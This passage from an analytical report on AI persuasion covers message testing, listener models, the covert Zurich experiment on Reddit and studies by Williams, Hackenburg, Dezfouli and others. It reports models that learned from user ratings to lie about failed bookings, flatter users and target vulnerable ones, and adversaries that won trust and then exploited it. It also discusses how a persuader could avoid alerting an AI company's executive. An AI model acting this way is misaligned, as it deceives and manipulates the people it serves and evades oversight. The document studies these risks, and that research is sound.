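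A message's effect can also change between the test and the campaign. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a message appealing to reciprocity looked promising. About two weeks later, a nearly identical experiment found no significant effect. The first result may have been luck, or Americans may have made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime. The effects of political messages may be more stable. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed tests of policy advertisements that other researchers had repeated after six months, and the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

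### Which message changed the listener's mind

After a long conversation, a persuader may know that the listener's belief has changed without knowing which message changed it. Machine learning researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. If a customer becomes more interested in a car over ten exchanges, the dealer can't tell whether the remark about brakes or the joke before it made the difference.

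One solution is for the persuader to choose at random between two options at every turn and compare the results of many conversations. If the effect of each choice doesn't depend on the others, every conversation provides evidence about all of them. But some choices may work only in combination, such as a joke that works only after a friendly opening. The persuader then has to compare whole sequences, and ten turns with two options each make 1,024 of them.

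Another solution is to ask for the listener's belief after every message, as Moore and colleagues did. This shows when each change happened, but repeated questions can themselves alter the answers, for instance by making people want to appear consistent. It can also be misleading to credit each message with the change that followed it. In that study, many of the people whose beliefs changed did so early and then drifted partly back. A system that assigned credit this way would overvalue opening messages and might count against later ones a drift that would have happened anyway.

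Moore and colleagues also looked at which kinds of rhetoric worked. Among 32 people, appeals to authority were associated with slightly smaller changes in belief (p = 0.048), and the same pattern appeared in 750 results from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. Neither set showed a clear effect of appeals to logic or emotion. These are correlations, so the persuader may have turned to authority when other arguments were failing.

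### How much a single conversation can teach

Closed-loop steering can work without large samples because the persuader gets feedback from the listener after every message and doesn't need to know what works on average.

This feedback works well for large reactions. Suppose a listener reports a belief before and after a message, and each report varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the message moves the listener 4 points in the intended direction, the reports will show a move in that direction 71% of the time. If it moves them only 1 point, the figure is 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A persuader can therefore quickly learn that a message has offended someone, but not that one phrasing is slightly better than another.

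Replies in words can be much more useful than ratings. When a customer says "I couldn't manage the repayments", the dealer learns what is preventing the sale, which wouldn't be clear from a rating that fell from 45 to 42. This information improves the listener model directly, but only if the customer is honest, and people often give a polite excuse to end a conversation.

An assistant that someone uses every day gets better feedback than a survey provides, because it can see whether the person still holds a belief a month later and acts on it. Barnes also expects regular use to make it easier to collect data on how people's opinions change. But users the assistant annoyed may have left, and a system that learns only from those who stayed will overestimate how well its methods work.

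### How much data a listener model saves

A good listener model can replace some of the tests. If its predictions of messages' effects have a typical error of 4 points, each prediction is about as accurate as a test on 39 people, since 25/√39 is about 4. For 1,000 drafts, the predictions replace tests on about 39,000 people in total. If the typical error is 1 point, each prediction is as accurate as a test on 625 people. Thompson sampling can start from these predictions and test the most promising drafts first.

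The saving is much smaller in the final comparison between good drafts. Measuring one draft's effect with a typical error of a quarter of a point takes 10,000 people. Adding a model's prediction with a typical error of 1 point reduces that to 9,375. For a strange draft, where the model's typical error might be more than 25 points, the prediction gives less information than one person's answer.

The listener model also has to learn from noisy feedback, but it can combine the results of many tests. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. If each were with a different person, they would be enough to test only about 3,000 messages separately, with 9,800 people per message. A model trained on all 30 million conversations could use what it learned from one message to predict the effects of others, as the models trained on headline tests did.

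Such a model could also suggest how to open a conversation with the head of an AI company. That person's replies might reveal a serious mistake, but they couldn't show whether another opening would have worked.

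## The cost and risk of testing messages on real people

A persuader can get feedback, however noisy, only by trying messages on somebody. In 2026, an online writer argued that language models learn from text how to predict people, but not how to intervene. A model reads about human conversations, and developers then train it against reward models built from human preferences. The writer concluded that it therefore gets almost no practice at saying something to a person, seeing how they react and trying something else.

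To provide that practice, a developer would have to hire huge numbers of people for the model to talk to, or find a cheap substitute, such as other AI systems playing the listener. The writer guessed that hiring people would be extremely expensive and that no substitute would be especially good. The writer therefore expected even very advanced AI to have fairly poor social skills. The doubt about substitutes looks justified, because when Wei and colleagues trained a model on a simulated juror, the model learned to invent evidence that the juror had no way to doubt.

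The writer allowed that general intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or that an AI might persuade people without social skill, for instance by knowing more than they do. At least one of these seems to have happened, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Practice could still determine how much more persuasive models can become, so the cost of practice matters.

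### What practice costs in money

*Risks from AI persuasion* makes the price look manageable. If people earn $20 an hour for chatting with an AI, a ten-minute chat costs about $3.33, and $100 million buys about 30 million chats. Detecting a 1-point difference between two messages' effects takes about 9,800 people per message, or 19,600 chats in total, so one comparison costs about $65,000 and $100 million would pay for about 1,500 comparisons. The table shows the cost of detecting other differences at the same price per chat, with and without asking people for their opinion beforehand.

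| Difference between messages | Cost of one comparison | With an earlier answer (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $2,600 | $500 |
| 1 point | $65,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.5 points | $260,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 points | $6.5 million | $1.2 million |

A town's tram campaign could not pay $65,000 to choose a leaflet, but some persuaders have far more money. Barnes puts digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and guesses that the world spends tens of billions on propaganda, though she had seen no estimate of propaganda spending that seemed reliable. Searching for an extraordinary message would also cost little by comparison. If one draft in 100,000 moved people by 40 points, testing 100,000 drafts on ten people each would cost about $3.3 million, with a 63% chance that at least one of the drafts was that persuasive.

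So cost alone would not stop a government or a large company from testing messages on paid participants. But this practice is rather artificial, because someone earning $20 an hour expects an argument and stays to the end, while most people can leave if they dislike where a conversation is going.

### A target who can be approached only once

More money also doesn't let a persuader start over with a particular person. If an AI tries and fails to talk the head of an AI company into something, the executive may realise what it was doing and be more suspicious of the next attempt.

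Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and each failure has a chance d of alerting the target, which ends the campaign. A persuader who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and failures never alert the target, the persuader will succeed eventually. If one failure in ten alerts the target, the overall chance of success is only about 9%, and if half of them do, it is about 2%. When half of failures alert the target, doubling each attempt's chance of working raises the overall chance to about 4%, while reducing alerts to one failure in ten raises it to about 9%. A persuader might therefore do better with remarks that pass for small talk when they fail than with its most powerful argument. These figures assume that an unnoticed failure does no harm. In practice, someone who has just turned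 an idea down may be harder to win over the next time.

Alerting the target also affects more than one conversation. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied how warnings help people resist persuasion, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little teaching about AI gives some protection. An alerted executive can warn colleagues and have the system switched off.

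The persuader could test the drafts on other people instead. Even if half the variance in the drafts' effects were particular to the executive, perfect tests on other people would achieve about 71% of the possible gain. But this calculation assumes that the executive is a typical member of the group tested. The executive has a real company to lose, unlike volunteers who imagine running an AI company, and the persuader could hardly recruit a few hundred people in the executive's position.

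Secretly testing messages on strangers also risks exposure. Suppose each trial has one chance in 10,000 of making somebody suspicious enough to report it. Over the 19,600 trials of one clean comparison, the chance of at least one report is about 86%. Because feedback is noisy, a persuader needs many trials to learn from it, and running that many makes exposure likely. A single complaint about an odd message usually has no consequences, but the test messages resemble each other and come from a limited set of accounts, so anyone who investigates one may find the rest.

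### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The forum is an unusually good place to practise persuasion because posters reveal both what they believe and which replies changed their minds.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments there without telling anyone. They described the method in a preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

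- *Generic* replies used only the text of the post.
- *Personalised* replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned* replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

In every condition, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked a winner through a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons. A researcher checked that the winning reply was harmless, and the software posted it under an ordinary-looking account after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

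Posters later deleted more than half of the 1,061 posts, which left 478 to analyse. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for replies by ordinary users. Because the 3% figure includes careless replies, the researchers also compared the AI with individual users. The personalised replies did better than 98% of the experts, defined as frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

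The tournament was a form of best-of-k selection in which a language model predicted which reply would work. But the researchers never posted a candidate picked at random, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the selection rather than the quality of the average draft.

The community-aligned model had the most training on this forum, but its replies did worst. It had learned only from comments that won, so it may have copied their style without learning what distinguished them from losing comments. Another possible explanation is that the drafts in this condition all came from one model, while those in the other conditions came from a mixture of three.

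*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) criticises the experiment for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system, and notes that some of the posters may themselves have been language models. Such problems probably don't account for the whole gap between 17% and 3%, but the experiment provides little evidence about smaller differences. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably telling 18.0% from 16.8% would require about 15,700 posts in each condition. At 478 usable posts every four months, collecting enough for two conditions would take about 22 years.

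#### How it came out and what followed

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, as their approved plan required. The moderators told users in late April, in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reprints. The AI accounts had pretended to be, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment gave a first-person account of being abused at age 15. The researchers had read each comment before it was posted and had allowed these. Alpert and Adams add that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

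These life stories are lies, which count as manipulation on any account, and a search for persuasive replies could easily favour them. If a judge ranks replies by how convincing they are, an invented survivor's moving story may well rank above an honest argument.

The university's ethics committee saw a plan for the project in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

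The moderators filed a complaint. The university investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first said that the insights were important, the risks minimal, and suppressing publication disproportionate. As criticism grew, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently gave up the dataset. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university's committee now plans to make its reviews stricter and to coordinate with online communities before such studies.

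The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts had posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas by the end of the experiment. The researchers say no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts. It told Research Live that its systems had identified most of them before the disclosure, though the company did not know that they belonged to an experiment. The other 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement.

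The case is therefore mixed evidence that exposure deters covert testing. The researchers lost their results because they reported themselves, which a propagandist would not have done. But a propagandist would still have lost most of the accounts and had to keep making new ones as detection improved.

Exposing a test also makes the platform harder for the next persuader to use. Reddit has refined its automated detection and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), is doing more to verify that its users are human. People may also become harder to persuade. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that if AI-written personas became common online, the reader would become impossible to persuade there.

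Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is highly persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside them. High costs and fear of exposure would explain this, but so would covert campaigns that nobody has noticed, just as the forum's users did not notice this one.

### Feedback that chatbots already get

The best reply to the practice-data argument is that chatbot companies can test messages on their own users, without hiring listeners or sneaking into forums. Enormous numbers of people talk to their products every day, and many rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day could in principle run about 500 comparisons of the $65,000 kind daily.

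A company could even search its existing records for conversations in which a user states an opinion, says they are open to changing it, and ends by writing that the chatbot has convinced them. It could then compare models by how often this happens and how many messages it takes. Some users would say they were convinced just to be polite, and such conversations may be a tiny share of the total, but a company with several billion conversations would still find many.

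*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from ratings like these. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by other language models. They trained it towards the replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process. They write that doing this with real people would be very costly and might be unethical, so their study ran into the obstacle that the practice-data argument describes.

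Within a few rounds, the model learned to do things its safety training had taught it to avoid. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rated encouragement highly. In another setting, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking system failed. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage them from travelling with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

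The model also learned to treat listeners differently. In one experiment, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and descriptions of their character hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to those users and sensible advice to the others. It did the same when the descriptions contained no such hint, as long as something else set the 2% apart. It learned whom to exploit from the ratings alone, since no one had given it a listener model or told it to look for vulnerable people.

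Such targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then talked users out of booking more often.

#### The flattering update to GPT-4o

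A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

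OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers and began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

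The episode confirms that ratings from real users can change how a model treats people. The ratings did not reveal the problem, because they measured what users liked, and users liked the flattery. The company noticed it within days of everyone getting the update. A change that affected 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

#### Pleasing people and changing their minds

Neither case shows a system learning to instil a belief that somebody chose in advance. Suppose two residents ask a chatbot about the proposed tram line, one in favour and one against. A system that has learned to please will tell both that they are right, while one that has learned to promote the tram will try to change the opponent's mind and will probably get a thumbs-down for it. Training on approval thus discourages the conversations a persuader would need for practice. In one of Williams and colleagues'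 settings, the model learned to agree strongly with its users' political views, however extreme. Barnes had similarly expected training on naive customer feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their existing beliefs.

The two kinds of learning can overlap, however. In another of the settings, simulated users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It had learned to bring about a particular decision because doing so led to good ratings, not because anyone had given it that goal. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic.

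A system that learns to please people also learns some things that would help a persuader, such as how to win trust and which remarks give offence. A company that wanted to promote the tram could keep the same users and training method, and reward the model for a rise in support instead of a thumbs-up. The practice-data argument is therefore weakest for a company that decides to train for persuasion. It applies better to a chatbot that pursues aims of its own, because the developer decides what the training rewards.

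Even a company would seldom get the chance to persuade its users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034, equivalent to 1 point.

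Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. The paid chats in Barnes's estimate have the same weakness, because they would train a model on conversations that few users would choose to have.

A chatbot trained on the results of covert argument might get better at it, but the effect is so small that learning would be slow. By the sample-size formula, detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 13,600 people in each group, each using the chatbot for eight weeks. Detecting the effect of the open conversation takes about 120 per group. A large company has enough users to run the covert test many times, but it would be secretly testing persuasion on its own customers, as the Zurich team did on Reddit's users, and any employee who knew could make it public.

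## Experiments that joined a predictor to a search

Several research teams have had enough participants or users to combine a predictor with a search. Each team trained a model to predict how people respond, searched for whatever the model scored highest, and tried the result on new people. The responses they tried to influence ranged from a click on a coloured square to an opinion about immigration.

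### A reward model that chose each reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these projects. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Each person rated their agreement with a political stance on a scale from 0 to 100. One stance was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The person then chatted with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them without mentioning this goal. A control group chatted about something else, such as dogs or working from home. Everyone then rated the stance again.

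The conversations covered 707 stances and lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee.

The first experiment supplied the training data for a listener model. The researchers made partial copies of 56,283 conversations (the first exchange, the first two, and so on) and trained the model, a version of GPT-4o, to predict from each copy how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep it from overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation.

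In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment) to each message the person sent. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring reply. This is best-of-k selection repeated at every turn. It is also closed-loop steering, because the scores depended on everything the person had said so far.

The search was shallow. The system scored about 84 candidate replies in a seven-turn conversation. It only estimated where each reply was likely to lead, whereas Stockfish would also have worked through the opponent's possible answers to each move and its own answers to those.

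With two versions of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, selection added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp. Both groups talked to the same persuader, and only the choice among its drafts differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of prediction and search. If the gains from seven choices add up, each choice added about a third of a percentage point. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, increased its effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp, according to a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

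With commercial models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, selection added only 0.63 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp. That figure averages changes of −0.08 pp in the second experiment and 0.80 pp in the third. By the best-of-k formula, scoring 20 candidates instead of 12 should increase the gain by only about 15%, so the two results probably differ because of chance or because the experiments tested different models.

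Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more consistent, which gave the reward model less variation to select from. In the formula, this corresponds to a smaller spread, σ. If nothing else changed, σ would have to be about a quarter as large to explain the difference. But a predictor also ranks drafts less accurately when they are more alike. If its errors are much larger than σ, halving σ cuts the gain to about a quarter, so a spread half as large could explain the difference.

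The reward model might have had a larger effect with more varied candidates. All the candidates for a given reply came from one set of instructions, so the model could choose between two ways of telling a story, but not between a story and a list of statistics. The researchers therefore regard their result as a lower bound.

They also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. This added 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Imitating successes had not helped the Zurich researchers on Reddit either. One likely reason is that large changes of opinion often come from people who were already ready to change their minds. The researchers adjusted for people's starting opinions and backgrounds, but that can't fully correct for this. The reward model, by contrast, also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

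### Bigger models, personal data and facts

Larger models were more persuasive. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with another 1.59 percentage points of persuasion. The trend was slightly steeper, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no trend.

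The companies' later training seems to have mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.19 pp the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

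The trend only weakly supports the prediction premise. Larger models probably predict people better, but they also know more facts and write better, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these advantages.

The 0.43 pp gain from personalisation is an average across three methods. In the simplest, the persuader's instructions included the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In the other two, the researchers trained either the persuader or the reward model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. No method added more than 1 pp to the 8.5 pp shift that conversations produced without personal data.

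Personalising the reward model is the most relevant method here because it puts the personal data into the listener model. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way, but a weak listener model could also produce a small gain. The comparison also understates the value of knowing the listener, because even a persuader without a profile could read what the person wrote during the chat. In a separate comparison, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 pp, and talking to the same model moved them 3.60 pp more. Some of that difference may come from answering the person's own objections, but a conversation also contains more words.

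The persuader's instructions made a bigger difference than personal data. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values and instructions to draw out the person's views at length before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction.

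Persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. Across the sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

Hackenburg and colleagues think this is also a key reason selection worked, since selection increased the number of claims the open models made. But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the 2.32 pp gain. The reward model must have been selecting for something else as well, perhaps claims that answered what the person had just said.

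### What happened to the truth, and what lasted

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims. On a sample of messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. Selection by the reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Instructions to use facts lowered it much more in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 78% with other instructions to 62%.

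The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion for a fixed total number of claims. With the factual instructions, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in a conversation, and it may have run short of good ones.

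This is much milder than the fabrication Wei and colleagues saw when they trained models against a simulated juror. Choosing among 12 ordinary drafts puts far less pressure on a persuader than repeatedly rewarding it for whatever works, and people can doubt what they read.

A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If 40% of the effect remains after each month, monthly conversations would eventually bring the total effect to about 1.7 times that of a single conversation. More frequent conversations could add up to more, but nobody in this study had them.

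The researchers also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would be. They had a statistical model predict the effect of each combination, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people 15.9 percentage points (pp), compared with 9.4 pp for an average conversation. Among people who started out disagreeing, the figures were 26.1 pp and 15.2 pp. The prediction for each conversation came from data that excluded it, so the optimizer's curse should not inflate the result much. Nearly a third of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate.

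An effect of 15.9 percentage points is large for a nine-minute conversation about politics. It would move a mild opponent at 40 on the scale to about 56, making them a mild supporter. If the effect faded at the same rate as that of the GPT-4o conversations, about 6 points would remain a month later.

### An adversary trained on simulated players

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people playing simple games and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, by having it play against this network and learn which moves pushed the network's choices towards a target. Finally, they ran the adversary on new people.

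Training the adversary directly on people would have been impractical, because it needed hundreds of thousands of training steps and people respond slowly. So the researchers used a faster substitute for human listeners, though proponents of the practice-data argument doubt that anyone can do this well.

In the first game, a player repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. Each choice revealed either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to get the player to choose one particular square. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither was better overall.

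The simulated players chose the target square 76.4% of the time, and 157 real players chose it 70% of the time. With equal rewards, the expected rate would be 50%, so about three-quarters of the simulated advantage carried over to people.

The adversary's main trick was to reward the target square until the player settled on it, then use up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. Some simulated players would try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward behind the other square just after they left it.

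The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and then tested it on the simulated human players. The players chose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Both adversaries came from the same kind of search and differed mainly in the model they were trained against. This is unusually direct evidence that better prediction makes a search more effective, although the researchers made this comparison only in simulation.

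In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how the player was doing. It placed more of them late in the game, when players were more likely to slip, but spread them out so that players would not become alert. Players made 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random.

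In the third game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. By practising on simulated investors, it had learned to win trust and then exploit it, a strategy nobody had programmed. The simulated investors invested more after a generous repayment because real investors had done so. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also did better at its task than the random partner, so the method works for benign goals too.

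Later research extended both the method and the defences against it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant secretly working against its human teammates learned how their trust changed and used this to damage the group's decisions. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed how reward schedules steer choices, using networks small enough to interpret, and proposed a way to audit systems for covert steering.

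Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may push people into situations that the training data didn't cover, where the network predicts badly. They used very small networks to limit this problem. The problem is worse for a persuader, because there are far more possible conversations than ways to hand out 50 smiley faces.

A person choosing between two squares has no prior opinion about them. The only reason to prefer one is the money, and the adversary decided where the money went. By contrast, a campaign for a tram line can tell people that trams are quiet, but it can't control how much noise residents hear when a tram passes.

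### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched far more candidates in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Their target was activity in the language network, a set of brain areas that respond when people read or hear language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the average response to a sentence from its internal representation in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. On sentences held back from training, the statistical model's predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38. Noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.56.

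The researchers scored about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among the highest, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among the lowest. Three new participants read both sets mixed in with the original sentences.

The response to the high-scoring sentences was 85.7% higher than the response to the original sentences, and the response to the low-scoring ones was 97.5% lower. These percentages are large partly because the response to an ordinary sentence is small. The shifts were 0.27 standard deviations up and 0.29 down relative to the variation in responses within a session, which includes scanner noise. When four more people read the sentences grouped into blocks of the same kind, the shifts were in the same directions but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%. Seven people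 in total are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

This is good evidence for the search premise in one narrow case. The chosen sentences had predicted responses far outside the range of the training sentences, where a model's errors are likely to be worst. They still had the intended effect, and on people who had contributed nothing to the training data. The model could predict the average activity of whole brain areas despite any chaos in individual neurons.

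Tuckute and colleagues also altered random sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. This worked less well than picking from sentences that somebody had already written. In two people, the altered sentences raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it. The researchers think this is because many of the altered sentences had turned into something like lists of words, which were absent from the model's training data.

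Responses in the language network were stronger when a sentence was surprising, ungrammatical or implausible, so the search had largely found sentences that take more effort to read, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will". This response is involuntary and has no connection with whether the reader agrees with the sentence, so producing it is very different from changing what the reader believes.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

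Meta has used prediction and search in a commercial product. Advertisers on Facebook can ask a language model to reword their text, then choose which versions to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to write text that people would click on.

They started with advertisements that people had written in several versions, with the same image and intended audience. From these they made about 7 million pairs and trained a reward model to predict which version in each pair had the higher click rate. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs. By the conversion used for the Upworthy headlines, that implies a correlation of about 0.22, compared with 0.91 for the best headline model.

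But the comparison is unfair to Meta's model because the headline test used only pairs with clearly different click rates, while Meta's data included versions with as few as 2,000 views. If two versions have true click rates of 3.3% and 3.1%, the better one will lose about 36% of the time at 2,000 views each, so even a perfect predictor would appear to get many such pairs wrong.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write text that scored well. Past a certain point in training, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, much as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. The researchers penalised long texts and large departures from the original model. They stopped the training early, using a second reward model trained on other data and a small number of human judgements to decide when.

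For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either this model or an earlier one that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The new model increased the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or roughly one extra click per 500 views. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be tiny or twice the estimate.

Some of the extra clicks may come from testing more versions on real people rather than from better sentences. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Facebook automatically favours the versions that do best. This testing is a second search on top of the first.

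Jiang and colleagues trained the model once, on records of human-written text. They point out that they could feed the results of the model's own advertisements back into training and repeat the process. Meta would not have to recruit anyone, since its users already supply the clicks. The researchers chose clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, and a change in belief would be even harder to observe through an advertising system.

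### How much the task constrained people

These experiments differ in how many ways people could respond and in how much they cared about the target.

| Experiment | What the model predicted | What the system searched | Result on people | Distance from a held belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | The next choice | Ways to place 50 rewards | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% expected | A choice with no prior preference |
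| Rare shapes (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Whether the player presses the key | Timing of the shapes | 11.7 errors instead of 9.5 | A slip of attention |
| Brain responses (Tuckute and colleagues) | Activity in language areas | 1.8 million sentences | 85.7% above or 97.5% below ordinary sentences | An involuntary response |
| Advertisements (Jiang and colleagues) | Which text gets more clicks | Texts, through training | Click rate of 3.3% instead of 3.1% | A moment's interest |
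| Political conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Change of opinion | 12 or 20 drafts of each reply | 2.32 pp more with open models, 0.63 pp with commercial ones | A stated political opinion |

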